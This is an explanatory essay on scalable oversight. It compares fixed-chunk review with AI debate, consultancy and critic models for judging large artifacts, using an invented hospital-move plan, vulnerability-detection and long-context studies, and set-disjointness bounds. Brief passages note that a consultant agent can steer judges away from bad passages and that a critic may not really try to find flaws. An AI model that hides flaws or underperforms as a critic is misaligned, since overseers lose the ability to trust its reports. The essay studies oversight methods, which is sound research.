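# Adversarial choice of passages versus fixed chunks in checking large artifacts

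## Two ways to check an artifact too large for its judge

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. One difficulty is the size of the work to be checked. When an AI system or a team of people delivers a novel, a codebase, a proof or a long plan, somebody has to accept or reject all of it after reading, or understanding, only some of it. The finished work is the *artifact*, and the person or model that gives the verdict is the *judge*.

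There are two main ways to check an artifact too large for its judge. In chunk review, someone cuts the artifact into pieces in advance, the judge assesses each piece alone, and a rule combines the results. In AI safety debate, two AI agents who know the whole artifact argue against each other and choose which passages the judge sees, so passages from opposite ends of the artifact can appear side by side. This *juxtaposition* is the obvious attraction of debate, but a single agent or a random draw could also put two passages together, so it isn't clear how much the opposition between the agents contributes.

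*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that AI-assisted programming has already raised the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) beyond what software teams' human reviewers can handle. At one mid-sized company, management ordered staff to double their output with AI, the review load rose to match, and AI review largely replaced human review. The software company StrongDM forbids human code review in the instructions it gives its agents.

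Code review is limited mostly by reviewers' time. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael describes a case where more time would not help much: an AI writes a big report on public policy or scientific experiments, and the people who asked for it don't understand the science well enough to judge whether it is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) isolates this case, with a judge who sees the problem and the proposed answer but is weaker than the model that wrote the answer. An AI judge can also fail to understand a text that fits entirely in its input window. *PRELUDE* (2025) tested whether models could tell if an invented backstory for a character fits the character's novel, and the best system in August 2025 trailed human readers by more than 15%. Models have improved a lot since then, so the figure is probably out of date, but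 being able to take in a whole book is still a separate ability from following it.

### A plan to move a hospital

One invented example can illustrate all the arguments. A hospital has to move to a new building, and the plan for the move is 120,000 words long, divided into 60 sections of 2,000 words each. The judge can read four sections at once and compare only those four. To read a fifth, the judge has to put one of them away.

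A *witness* for a flaw is a set of passages that, seen together, is enough to show the flaw. It may be one paragraph or a very large part of the plan, and the seven cases below differ mainly in the size of their witnesses.

- **(a) An error inside one section.** Section 22 orders 40 beds for a ward that, according to the same section, has 46 patients.
- **(b) A contradiction between distant sections.** Under section 7 a ward stays open through June. Under section 48 the contractors cut the power to that ward in May.
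- **(c) A clash that is only apparent.** Section 7 keeps the ward open in June, and under section 31 all its nurses leave for the new building on the first of that month. Section 55 brings in agency nurses to cover June. The plan is fine on this point, but a judge who has seen only sections 7 and 31 will think it is broken.
- **(d) A wrong total.** The plan has 1,024 budget lines. Each is correct, and the stated sum is not.
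- **(e) A circle.** Sixteen statements in different sections have the form "this department moves only after that one". Radiology waits for the operating theatres, the theatres wait for sterile supply, and so on until the sixteenth department, which waits for radiology. Nobody can move first. Drop any one of the sixteen statements and the other fifteen are perfectly workable.
- **(f) A term with a trail.** Section 3 contains a promise that "essential services" will never stop. The definition in section 19 refers to a class of departments, section 33 ties that class to staffing levels, and section 52 changes the levels. Only a reader who follows the whole trail learns that intensive care no longer counts as essential.
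- **(g) An unsound strategy.** Every section is competent and accepts a small, reasonable risk. All the risks fall in the same six weeks, and the plan as a whole is a bad idea.

Case (b) has a real counterpart in checking long stories. *Lost in Stories* (2026) presents a benchmark for the ways long AI-written stories contradict themselves. Its automated checker must support each alleged contradiction with exact quotations, which are in effect a witness.

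### Chunk review as a procedure

Chunk review needs the artifact, a *fixed partition* and an *aggregation rule*. The partition divides the artifact into chunks before the review starts, and the judge assesses each chunk without looking at the others. The aggregation rule turns the chunk results into one verdict on the whole. For the hospital plan, the simplest partition is fifteen chunks of four consecutive sections. The judge reads sections 1 to 4, writes down a verdict, and then does the same for sections 5 to 8 and each later chunk. The rule might be "reject the plan if any chunk contains a serious error", or it might be an average of fifteen scores.

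With fixed chunks, the judge reads every word, several judges can work in parallel, and nobody with an interest in the outcome chooses what the judge looks at. But no judge sees the lines in sections 7 and 48 together.

The best-known working system of roughly this kind is described in OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers wanted to use human ratings to train a model to summarize whole novels, without paying people to read the novels. They estimated that having someone read each entire book would cost over 50 times as much per data point. So a fixed algorithm cut each book into chunks, and the model summarized every chunk. The system then joined several summaries together for the model to summarize, and repeated this until it had a summary of the whole book. Three rounds of merging were enough for books of hundreds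 of thousands of words. At every level, human labelers rated a summary against a short input, which was a passage of the book at the lowest level and a series of lower-level summaries after that.

Here the aggregation rule is itself a summary of summaries, so anything that a chunk summary leaves out is gone by the next level. The partition was also not perfectly blind. A passage from late in a book makes little sense alone, and Wu and colleagues therefore gave the model its earlier summaries from the same level as context. Even so, by their own account, the results often missed important details or failed to grasp the broader context. They left it open how far natural tasks can be split up like this at all. (Summarizing is also a more forgiving job than hunting for flaws, since a decent summary can survive the loss of one sentence in section 48.)

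### Debate as a procedure

The debate proposal also comes from OpenAI, and is three years older. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, define a game with five rules:

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which agent won. The instruction might be to pick whoever said the most useful true thing.
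5. The game is zero-sum: one agent's win is the other's loss.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The agents don't list everything that bears on the choice, such as beaches, prices or the weather. All the possible points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and the debate follows a single path down it.

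In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes, who had run debate trials with human players, explained how one path can give the judge evidence about the rest of the tree. One debater has the full tree of arguments in mind, and the other walks down it looking for a leaf with a flaw. If the walker is good at this and the leaf they reach is sound, the judge has reason to trust all the leaves nobody visited. Barnes is explicit that a single transcript is evidence only if the losing side played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms. Debate was proposed primarily as a way of training agents, with the expectation that a trained agent could be asked for its answer without a debate. But someone who uses debate to check one particular hospital plan is relying on how well the opponent plays that day.

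All of this rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat it as an empirical claim that could be true in some settings and false in others. In competitive debating, a speaker loses points for leaving an argument unanswered, but here an agent wins by exposing one flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, however many others the opponent has made. Without this rule, a debate about a large artifact would have to cover everything and would be as long as the artifact.

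The 2018 paper introduces passages in a later part, where it relaxes the simplest version of the game. A question may involve something too big to show a person, such as a 10-gigapixel picture of the sky or the whole internet. An answer may also be too big, such as a 100-page summary of how effective quantitative easing (large-scale bond buying by a central bank) has been. In both cases, the agents state their full answers at the start and then reveal small parts of them during the argument, so most of the 100 pages stay hidden. If Bob's summary would do harm, Alice is supposed to be able to warn the judge by showing the harmful parts.

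Debate works only if no agent can fake what it reveals. Two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever uncovers the coin. Later experiments meet this condition by having software check quotations against the source. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper from 2025, describes the usual set-up, in which the judge of a reading-comprehension question sees only short verified quotes from the text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters argue in free text, support their points with quotes and interact with the judge.

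For the hospital plan, the question could be whether the plan is fit to carry out. Alice says yes and Bob says no. Bob quotes a line from section 7 and a line from section 48, and says they mean the ward will be open but dark. Alice can concede, dispute his reading, or quote another passage that changes the conclusion. The judge decides after seeing perhaps a few hundred of the plan's 120,000 words. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, an idealized judge needs to inspect only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's size.

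*Amplification* is closely related to debate but has no opponent. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe a person who can't answer a question and so splits it into subquestions, passes those to copies of an AI model and combines the answers. The model then learns to imitate the combined result, and the cycle repeats with the better model. They apply the idea to identifying the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. The person reads only small parts of the document, as needed, and hopes to break the question down until each piece depends on an isolated fact. In the hospital example, the judge has to think to ask which wards are open in June, and then which wards lose power before then. Irving and colleagues see an advantage for debate here, because an agent trying to win may find a subquestion that no human would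 have thought of.

### Coverage, informed selection and replies

People who explain why debate should beat chunk review tend to say that the adversary chooses the passages. That phrase covers three separate things.

*Coverage of combinations* is how many sets of passages the judge sees together. The 60 sections form 1,770 pairs and 487,635 sets of four. Each sitting with four sections covers six pairs, so a judge would need at least 295 sittings to see every pair. Choosing the sections takes no skill or knowledge of the plan. A fixed schedule could cover every pair, and so could random draws if they went on long enough.

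*Informed selection* is choice by an agent that has read the whole artifact. Such an agent can go directly to sections 7 and 48 and needs one sitting. If it picks each passage based on what earlier passages and statements showed, the selection is also *adaptive*. Neither requires an opponent. A *critic*, a single agent asked to point out flaws, selects in this way. So does the agent in a *consultancy*, who argues for an answer before the judge with nobody on the other side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to the ordinary position of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. An agent that knows where the bad passages are can also avoid showing them to the judge, and this caused many of the judges' mistakes in consultancies with human players.

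Only debate includes *replies by an opponent*. They make the selection of passages *adversarial*, because each agent earns its reward by defeating the other's claim. In case (c), a critic eager to find faults shows the judge sections 7 and 31 and stops, but an opponent with something to lose shows the judge section 55. The threat of a reply can also be enough. Irving and colleagues noticed this in a game where two players argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may uncover one pixel. Alice can state a pixel's colour without uncovering it. If she is lying, Bob wins by uncovering it, so if he leaves it covered he has in effect agreed with her. Similarly, Alice could tell the judge in one sentence what section 55 provides, and Bob's failure to quote the section against her would count in her favour.

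A trial that compares only debate and fixed chunks changes coverage, informed selection and replies all at once, so a win for debate would not show which of them was responsible. A cleaner design has a separate condition for each. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a LessWrong post of August 2026, compares random selection, one choosing agent and two opposing agents on small images. With judges trained for the task, it found debate about as effective as consultancy. The sections below discuss the three factors one at a time, starting with what the judge can find when nobody chooses the passages.

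## What independent review of fixed chunks can detect

One formula describes review in which nobody chooses the passages:

V = g(h(x1), h(x2), ..., h(xm))

The chunks are x1 to xm, h is the judge's review of one chunk, g is the aggregation rule, and V is the verdict on the whole artifact. For the hospital plan, m is 15 and each chunk is four consecutive sections. Because h takes only one chunk at a time, g can use information in the second chunk that bears on the twelfth only if h(x2) includes it. What the method can detect therefore depends on what h reports.

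### Yes/no verdicts

Suppose h returns only "sound" or "flawed", and g rejects the plan if h returns "flawed" for any chunk. This finds defect (a), the ward with 46 patients and 40 beds, because both numbers are in section 22 and the judge reads them together.

Independent review of fixed chunks misses defect (b), the ward that loses its power while it is still open. The two conflicting lines are in the second and twelfth chunks, and neither is a defect on its own. An otherwise identical plan with the power cut in July instead of May would be sound. A judge who makes no mistakes returns "sound" for all fifteen chunks of both plans. Because g gets the same input for both, it must give the same output, so it either accepts the bad plan or rejects the good one. This is true whether g is a vote, an average or a highly capable AI model.

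The best data on how common such flaws are come from computer security, where the usual chunk is a single function (a named block of code that other code can call). Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for finding vulnerabilities, and 88% of them asked a model to decide whether a single function is vulnerable. They then drew 300 functions labelled "vulnerable" from three popular datasets, and two security researchers spent over 150 hours going through the patches. Only 151 of the functions were the source of a vulnerability, and in every case the researchers needed information from outside the function to tell, usually another function that it calls or the values that its callers pass in.

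The figure of 0 out of 151 depends on a strict standard. In one of Risse and colleagues' examples, a function divides by a number without checking that it isn't zero. Anyone can see the missing check from the function alone, but they still count the flaw as needing context, because every caller might already rule out zero. That is fair if the question is whether the program is vulnerable. A reviewer who only wants a list of places to look would get more out of single functions than 0 out of 151 suggests. But the list would be very long, since most of the functions labelled secure would also be dangerous in a program that called them badly.

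Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Is the Verifier*, got a lower figure in a different way. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the code of 138 vulnerable functions, each with a summary of the confirmed defect, and had it decide whether each function alone was enough for a correct verdict. It decided that 99 (71.7%) were not. In 60% of those 99, the missing evidence was inside a function that the vulnerable one calls, and in 19% it was a check on the caller's side. Knowing the defect probably made it easier to see in the code, so the true share could be higher. On the other hand, Li and colleagues were arguing for a tool that fetches outside evidence. Even at 71.7%, function-by-function review lacks the information it needs for most real vulnerabilities.

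An example in *VULPO* (2025) closely resembles defect (b). In CVE-2025-21982 (the catalogue number of a known vulnerability), a function calls a helper and uses the result without checking it. The helper calls a second helper, which returns nothing if the computer has run out of memory, and the program then crashes. Nothing in the calling function shows that this can happen. Small models such as Qwen3-4B consistently classified such code as safe when they saw only the calling function. When the helper's code was included, the model could identify the missing check.

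Detectors that see one function at a time still get high scores on the standard datasets. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the word counts of each function, and it did about as well as the state-of-the-art systems. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a chunk reviewer finds flaws. In a harder test, a model judges both the vulnerable and the patched version of a function and gets credit only if both answers are right. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.7, got 27.3% of pairs right, where random guessing would get 25%. Their own system, a small model that can query a map of the whole program, got 37.8%. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) suggests that adding surrounding code without selecting it carefully is not enough.

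### Summaries that can be merged

Chunk review gets a lot stronger if h may return a few numbers or sentences. Call a summary *mergeable* if someone who has the summaries of two chunks can work out the summary of both together without going back to the text, and if the result stays short however many chunks there are. Several useful properties have one:

| Property of the whole plan | What each chunk reports | What the aggregation rule does |
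| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of wards without a named manager | A count, if each ward has one entry | Adds the counts |
| Total budget | A subtotal | Adds the subtotals |
| Latest completion date | The latest date in the chunk | Keeps the latest |
| Average cost per budget line | A subtotal and a number of lines | Adds up both, then divides |
| Second-cheapest item | The two cheapest items | Keeps the second-cheapest of all |

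g can't compute the overall average from the chunks' averages alone when the chunks have different numbers of lines.

Defect (d), the wrong total, is now within reach. Each chunk's review adds up the budget lines in that chunk, g adds the fifteen subtotals, and the result doesn't match the sum stated in the plan. (Two debaters could settle the same point by halving the list again and again, with far less reading for the judge.)

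Other properties, such as the median, have no short summary. Say one chunk contains 100 different costs and another contains 99. The median of all 199 is the 100th smallest. Any of the 100 costs in the first chunk can be the median, depending on how many costs in the second chunk are below all of those 100 and how many are above all of them. A summary of the first chunk therefore has to keep all 100.

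Independent review of fixed chunks can detect some contradictions. If the designer of the review requests a list of ward dates and power cuts from each chunk, g can compare the fifteen lists and find defect (b). Lists of staffing by month would also settle case (c), the apparent shortage of nurses. This works for every kind of contradiction the designer anticipated. A summary that could expose every possible contradiction would have to be nearly as long as the chunk.

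In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a "planner" model that reads the task and writes instructions for worker models, which each get a chunk, and for a manager model, which combines their reports. When the task was to find the second-smallest number in a long list, the planner instructed each worker to return the two smallest numbers in its chunk. If workers get only the original question, they leave out the smallest number in each chunk, and the manager may not be able to recover the answer. The planner's instructions worked clearly better than plain ones on this kind of task and on a question-answering task.

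Xu and colleagues split the loss of such a system into three terms that add up (each is the negative logarithm of a ratio of scores):

loss = task loss + aggregation loss + model loss

Model loss comes from workers making mistakes on their own chunks (errors in h), and aggregation loss comes from a manager combining correct reports badly (errors in g). Task loss is what remains when the workers and the manager do as well as the report format permits. If workers report only yes/no verdicts, missing defect (b) is entirely task loss.

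They also tested two mid-sized models on texts of 128,000 tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The table gives the score for reading the text whole and the best score from reading it in chunks, out of seven chunk sizes.

| Task | Llama 70B, whole | Llama 70B, chunks | GPT-4o mini, whole | GPT-4o mini, chunks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look up one stored value | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
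| Find the k-th largest or smallest number | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Name a masked character in a script | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

On the number task, both models scored higher reading the list in chunks than the stronger GPT-4o did reading it whole (0.33). Chunking did not help them on the masked-character task, where the model has to identify a character from how the others deal with that person, and the clues are spread throughout the script. Llama's score fell to 0.04 with chunks of 1,000 tokens. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens did not help either.

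These scores come from 2024 models and are out of date. Xu and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if a model's loss grows faster than the length of the text, a system of weaker models working on chunks outperforms it beyond some length. But the proof assumes that the loss stays finite when the text is split, which is false for yes/no verdicts on whether two chunks contradict each other.

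### What the summaries leave out

Wu and colleagues built a system that summarized books from summaries of their parts. They had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate its summaries from 1 to 7. A little over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and on average they were much worse than the human-written ones. Whole-book scores were also lower than the scores for any single step, because errors accumulated from level to level. Labelers compared each summary only to its direct input, so whoever rated the next level up would take a mistake in a low-level summary as part of the book. Moving the chunk boundaries at random produced noticeably different summaries of the same book.

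In one error, the model was given only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which somebody asks the main character for her hand, and it wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he means a dance. Wu and colleagues also worried about details too minor for any chapter summary, like small signs of resentment that add up to a major theme of the book. Defect (g), the small risks that all fall in the same six weeks, is similar. A review that listed each chunk's risks by week could catch it, but only if somebody thought to sort them by week beforehand.

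That system was built on GPT-3. Current models write far better summaries, but they still have to leave things out, and an omission can hide a flaw from a judge who works from summaries or create one. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, had several models summarize 200 fairy tales in about 1,000 words each, then ran an AI detector for plot holes (breaks in a story's own logic) on the originals and the summaries. The detector flagged 31% of the originals and 45% of the summaries by GPT-4o, which did best. A rate of 31% on old fairy tales suggests a lot of false alarms, so only the difference is informative. In one tale, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the brothers, so the dragon chases the prince while supposedly asleep.

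### Covering every combination

The judge can also keep to raw text and read many more windows of four sections. One pass over the hospital plan shows the judge 15 × 6 = 90 of the 1,770 pairs of sections, or 5%. If the judge must see two sections together to find a flaw, and those two are equally likely to be any pair, one pass has a 95% chance of not showing them together.

Covering every pair takes slightly more than the 295 windows given by the simple count. Each of the 60 sections has to appear with 59 others and appears with only three per window, so it must be in at least 20 windows. That requires at least 60 × 20 / 4 = 300 windows in total. An easy schedule is to group the sections into 30 couples (1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on) and show the judge every combination of two couples, which takes 435 windows.

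The numbers get much bigger when detecting a flaw requires three or four sections. The table gives the simple lower bounds, with a person's reading time at 240 words a minute.

| Goal | Windows, at least | Words to read | Hours for a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pass | 15 | 120,000 | 8 |
| Every pair | 295 | 2.4 million | 164 |
| Every triple | 8,555 | 68 million | 4,750 |
| Every set of four | 487,635 | 3.9 billion | 271,000 |

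No hospital will pay a person to do more than the first row, or perhaps the second if the stakes are very high. With a model, at an assumed $5 per million input tokens, the 435-window schedule costs about $23 and checking every triple costs about $460, excluding the model's output. That is affordable for a plan of this size, and it finds defect (b) without an adversary or anyone choosing passages, provided that the judge recognizes the clash when it sees sections 7 and 48 together.

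The approach becomes impractical as the artifact grows. Doubling the number of sections quadruples the windows needed to cover every pair and multiplies the windows needed for every triple by eight. A codebase of 10,000 files, read four at a time, needs over 8 million windows just for the pairs. A wider window greatly reduces the number. A judge who can take in 20 sections at once could divide the plan into six blocks of ten and read two blocks at a time, covering every pair of sections in 15 windows.

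Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, tested a task where the work grows with the number of pairs. The text was a 32,000-token list of short questions, and each of 20 queries required the model to consider nearly all pairs of entries. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the list directly. Zhang and colleagues then stored the text outside the model and let GPT-5 write programs that passed pieces of it to a smaller model, which could split them further. The score rose to as much as 76.0, and the average cost rose from 16 to 39 cents per query. This shows that quadratic work can be affordable, but the task was an easy case because each entry belongs to a category. A program can have a model label each entry once and then do all the pairing in ordinary code, which wouldn't work for 2,000-word sections of a hospital plan because they can't be reduced to labels.

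### False alarms

More windows also give the judge more chances to be wrong. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of sound windows, independently each time. A sound plan then has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm over 15 windows and an almost 99% chance over 435, so a rule that rejects a plan after any flag would reject nearly every plan. Case (c) is almost certain to cause a false alarm under the pairwise schedule, because the only window that contains both sections 7 and 31 also contains 8 and 32 but not section 55, which covers the agency nurses.

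Ahuja and colleagues tried an extreme version of this on short stories, about half of which contained a plot hole. A small model trained to recognize contradictions compared every ordered pair of sentences in each story. It was right 53% of the time about whether a story had a plot hole. On a stricter score that also required identifying the right sentences, it got 0.04, while a program that always answered "no error" got 0.50. Ahuja and colleagues attribute the poor results to sentences that seem contradictory in isolation but are consistent within the story.

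A modern judge would do better than that small model, but it would still raise false alarms. In a test reported in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), an automatic judge looked for consistency errors in 36 AI-written stories. Human readers confirmed four of its eight findings, and it missed one error that they had found. These counts are very small. Contradictions in fiction may also be deliberate, for example to set up a surprise ending, which is rarely the case in hospital plans. The checker in *Lost in Stories* can't tell deliberate contradictions from mistakes.

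A follow-up round would clear up many of the false alarms. The judge could reread each flagged pair together with the other 58 sections, two at a time. That takes 29 windows per alarm, one of which contains section 55. Five alarms would add 145 windows, only a third of the original 435. The schedule would no longer be fixed, since the earlier verdicts determine what the judge reads next. If the explanation were spread over two sections, the follow-up would need 1,653 windows per alarm.

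### Judges that can read everything

The hospital plan is about 160,000 tokens long. GPT-5 accepts 272,000, so a judge like it could read the whole plan at once, with every combination of passages in view. The case for chunks would then depend on how well models follow a text that long.

Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, collected 1,001 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about 67 novels from people who had read them. Models got the whole book and scored on a pair only if they judged both claims correctly. Guessing gives 25%, and the best model, GPT-4o, got 55.8%. New readers of some of the books checked 152 of the claims and agreed with the original labels on 97.4%. Annotators recorded how much text it took to settle 121 of the pairs: one or two sentences for 12.4%, a single longer passage for 39.7%, and the whole book for 47.9%. So a reviewer who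 saw each chunk alone could settle about half of these pairs at best. GPT-4o did worse with only the 50 excerpts that best matched a claim's wording than with the whole book (51.0% against 58.2%, on nearly the same claims).

Newer models are much better at long texts, but their performance still declines with length. In *Oolong*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) tested questions that require counting and comparing many small items spread over the input. Most models scored below 50% on inputs of 128,000 tokens. On the benchmark's synthetic questions, Gemini 3 Pro led by a clear margin on shorter inputs but was only about level with Claude Sonnet by 256,000 tokens. The models labeled single items well enough but had trouble finding the relevant ones and adding them up. Bertsch and colleagues point out that a program could solve the synthetic half of the benchmark by having a model label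 each item separately and then counting the labels, which is a mergeable summary. The other half asks about details such as dice rolls and spells in transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, which don't divide as easily.

Finding contradictions may be harder than counting. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) describes tests on sets of documents like those a search step supplies to a model. Contradictions inside a single document were generally the hardest type to detect, with accuracies between 0.006 and 0.456, and contradictions between two documents were the easiest. This fits the idea that it helps to present two passages side by side as separate objects, although the models tested are now old. Ahuja and colleagues found that length mattered even for short stories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and English majors were both right 76% of the time when checking stories averaging 731 words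 for plot holes. On stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, the best model tested, o1, was right 61% of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. Four sections of the hospital plan total 8,000 words. If current judges had the same weakness, even their verdicts on single chunks would be unreliable.

Splitting a text can also worsen results when the model could comfortably read it whole. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) compares the recursive method of Zhang and colleagues to the same models reading the text directly. Below about 131,000 tokens, the recursive method often did worse. The jump from 0.1 to 76.0 on the pairs task is therefore not typical, and for many questions about a text of moderate length, it is simplest to let the model read the text directly.

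*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (September 2026) reports that when a judge reads a story of 50,000 or 100,000 words in one go and lists its contradictions, the list grows much more slowly than the story. Even a long list from one reading is therefore probably incomplete, and a short one is weak evidence that the story is consistent. The paper's remedy combines the two methods by having the judge look for errors only in the last 10,000 words or so, but check each one against everything that came before.

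The paper applies this only to the end of each story, but a reviewer could go through the hospital plan the same way in 12 passes, each comparing the next 10,000 words with all the earlier ones. The judge would read 780,000 words in total, a third of the minimum needed to cover every pair of sections with four-section windows, and would still see every pair together. But it would have to connect section 48 with a line in section 7, with forty sections in between.

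## What is gained when an agent who has read everything picks the passages

When an informed agent picks the passages, the judge can see defect (b), the ward that stays open without power, by reading only sections 7 and 48, which total 4,000 words. A judge who draws two sections at random gets that pair on average once in 1,770 tries, after about 7 million words of reading, and a schedule that covers every pair still takes over 2 million. The whole plan still has to be read, but the agent reads it instead of the judge. At $5 per million input tokens, a model can read it once for about 80 cents.

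The agent doesn't even have to be trustworthy, as long as software checks its quotations, because the judge can see that the two lines conflict. (In case (c), by contrast, two genuine quotations would mislead the judge.)

### Set disjointness

Computer scientists have studied a formal version of this gap since the 1980s under the name *set disjointness*. Two people each hold a list of items drawn from the same n items and want to know whether any item is on both lists. They can compute as much as they like, and the only measure of difficulty is how many bits they must send each other.

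Suppose the hospital plan covers 32 wards for 32 weeks, which gives n = 1,024 possible commitments that a given ward is open in a given week. One reviewer has sections 1 to 30 and lists the commitments made there. Another has sections 31 to 60 and lists the ward-weeks without power, when the ward cannot open. The plan is broken if any ward-week is on both lists. Someone who knows of a clash can name it in log2 n = 10 bits, five for the ward and five for the week, and each reviewer then checks one entry on their own list. Without that person, reviewers who must never be wrong have to exchange n + 1 = 1,025 bits in the worst case.

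Chattopadhyay and Pitassi, in *The Story of Set Disjointness*, prove this by swapping parts of two plans. In some week, plan A opens surgery and cuts the power to maternity, while plan B opens maternity and cuts the power to surgery. Neither plan has a clash. If the reviewers exchanged exactly the same messages for both, they would also exchange those messages for a plan that combined A's commitments with B's power cuts, because the first reviewer would see what they saw in A and the second would see what they saw in B. They would again conclude that there is no clash, although surgery would be open without power. A and B must therefore produce different messages. The same is true of any two different plans that put every ward-week on exactly one of the two lists. There are 2^n such plans, so telling them apart takes n bits. The reviewers need one more bit because they also need a message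 for plans that clash.

*The Probabilistic Communication Complexity of Set Intersection* (Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger, 1992) proves that the amount reviewers must communicate still grows in proportion to n even if they may toss coins and give the wrong answer up to a third of the time. Razborov (1992) found a simpler proof. In the hard cases that Chattopadhyay and Pitassi use to present it, each list contains about a quarter of all the items. Three times out of four the lists have nothing in common, and otherwise they clash by sharing exactly one item. Any large group of cases that lead to the same messages includes a fixed proportion with a clash, so answering "no clash" would be wrong for many of them.

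Independent review of fixed chunks is a weaker version of this game, because the reviewers don't talk to each other and each sends one report to the aggregation rule. The bound therefore applies to the reports too. The reports from either half of the plan must together contain on the order of n bits, whatever the aggregation rule.

For ward-weeks alone, the reports could easily include both lists, since a list of 1,024 yes/no entries takes up only 128 bytes. The theorem matters when n counts everything that one half of the plan might assert and the other half might deny. That number grows with the length of the plan, and the reports have to grow with it until they are about as long as the chunks. Reports that are longer but still short of that cover more of the possible clashes but not all of them. The number of bits needed to name a clash hardly grows, and 20 bits are enough for a million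 possible items.

### What the worst case leaves out

Real plans are often easier than this, partly because the lists may be short. *The Randomized Communication Complexity of Set Disjointness* (Håstad and Wigderson, 2007) shows that if each list has k items, the reviewers need only on the order of k bits, however large n is. Both reviewers look at the same long sequence of random subsets of the items. The first reviewer announces the number of the first subset that contains their entire list, which takes about k bits. The second reviewer crosses off the items on their own list that are outside that subset, since none of them can clash. If the lists have nothing in common, this removes about half of the second list. The reviewers then repeat the step on what remains of the lists, with whoever has the shorter list announcing, and the total number of bits stays proportional to k. If a list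 stops shrinking, they conclude that there is a clash.

Reviewers who work independently can't use this method, because each step depends on the one before. They can instead list their k items, using about log2 n bits for each. For a plan with 40 opening dates and 40 power cuts, short reports are enough, provided someone asked for them.

The communication needed also falls when the two lists are independent. Chattopadhyay and Pitassi give a bound for such lists that grows like √n, up to a logarithmic factor. When n is 10,000, √n is only 100. *Communication Complexity of Disjointness under Product Distributions* (Hunter, Milojević and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the best bounds for this case. Bottesch, Gavinsky and Klauck show that if the lists share c bits of information, the communication needed is proportional to √(n(c + 1)), which is about √n when c is 0 and about n when c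 is close to n.

Independence is a poor assumption for a hospital plan, though. The people who wrote section 48 had probably seen some version of section 7 and tried to schedule the power cuts around the open wards. The lists in the two sections fit together closely except for one slip, as they do in the hard cases. So the worst case is less unusual than it sounds, at least for plans with many commitments.

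The model also simplifies the task for both sides by assuming that reviewers read their own half perfectly and know in advance what the n items are. The helper's log2 n bits do not include the work of finding the clash. An agent that has to search for the clash may miss it, so how much informed selection gains in practice is an empirical question.

### Proving a flaw and proving soundness

Even a perfect helper gives a one-sided gain. A reviewer who is told which ward-week is on both lists can check it at once, but there is no equally short proof that the lists have nothing in common. By the swapping argument, if the same message convinces both reviewers that plan A has no clashes and that plan B has none, it also convinces them about a mixture that takes one list from each plan and does have a clash. In the worst case, the helper needs n bits to prove that a plan has no clashes. Göös and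 Watson (2016) describe set disjointness, the question of whether two lists have nothing in common, as the preeminent coNP-complete problem in communication complexity. For problems in coNP, a "no" always has a short proof, but a "yes" may not.

A judge who sees sections 7 and 48 has good reason to send the plan back, no matter who picked them. But if the critic finds nothing, the judge's confidence in the plan should depend on how good the critic is at finding flaws and whether it is trying. Suppose a third of all such plans have a serious flaw and the critic never raises a false alarm. If the critic finds 80% of the flaws, a plan in which it finds nothing still has a 9% chance of being flawed. If it finds 45%, the chance is 22%. If it isn't trying, the chance stays at 33%.

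A critic might not try to find flaws because it is a copy of the model that wrote the plan, or because its training rewarded short and polite reports. The judge can't tell from one empty report whether the critic tried. But researchers can plant flaws and count how many the critic finds, as the main experiments on critics roughly did.

### Critics that read the whole answer

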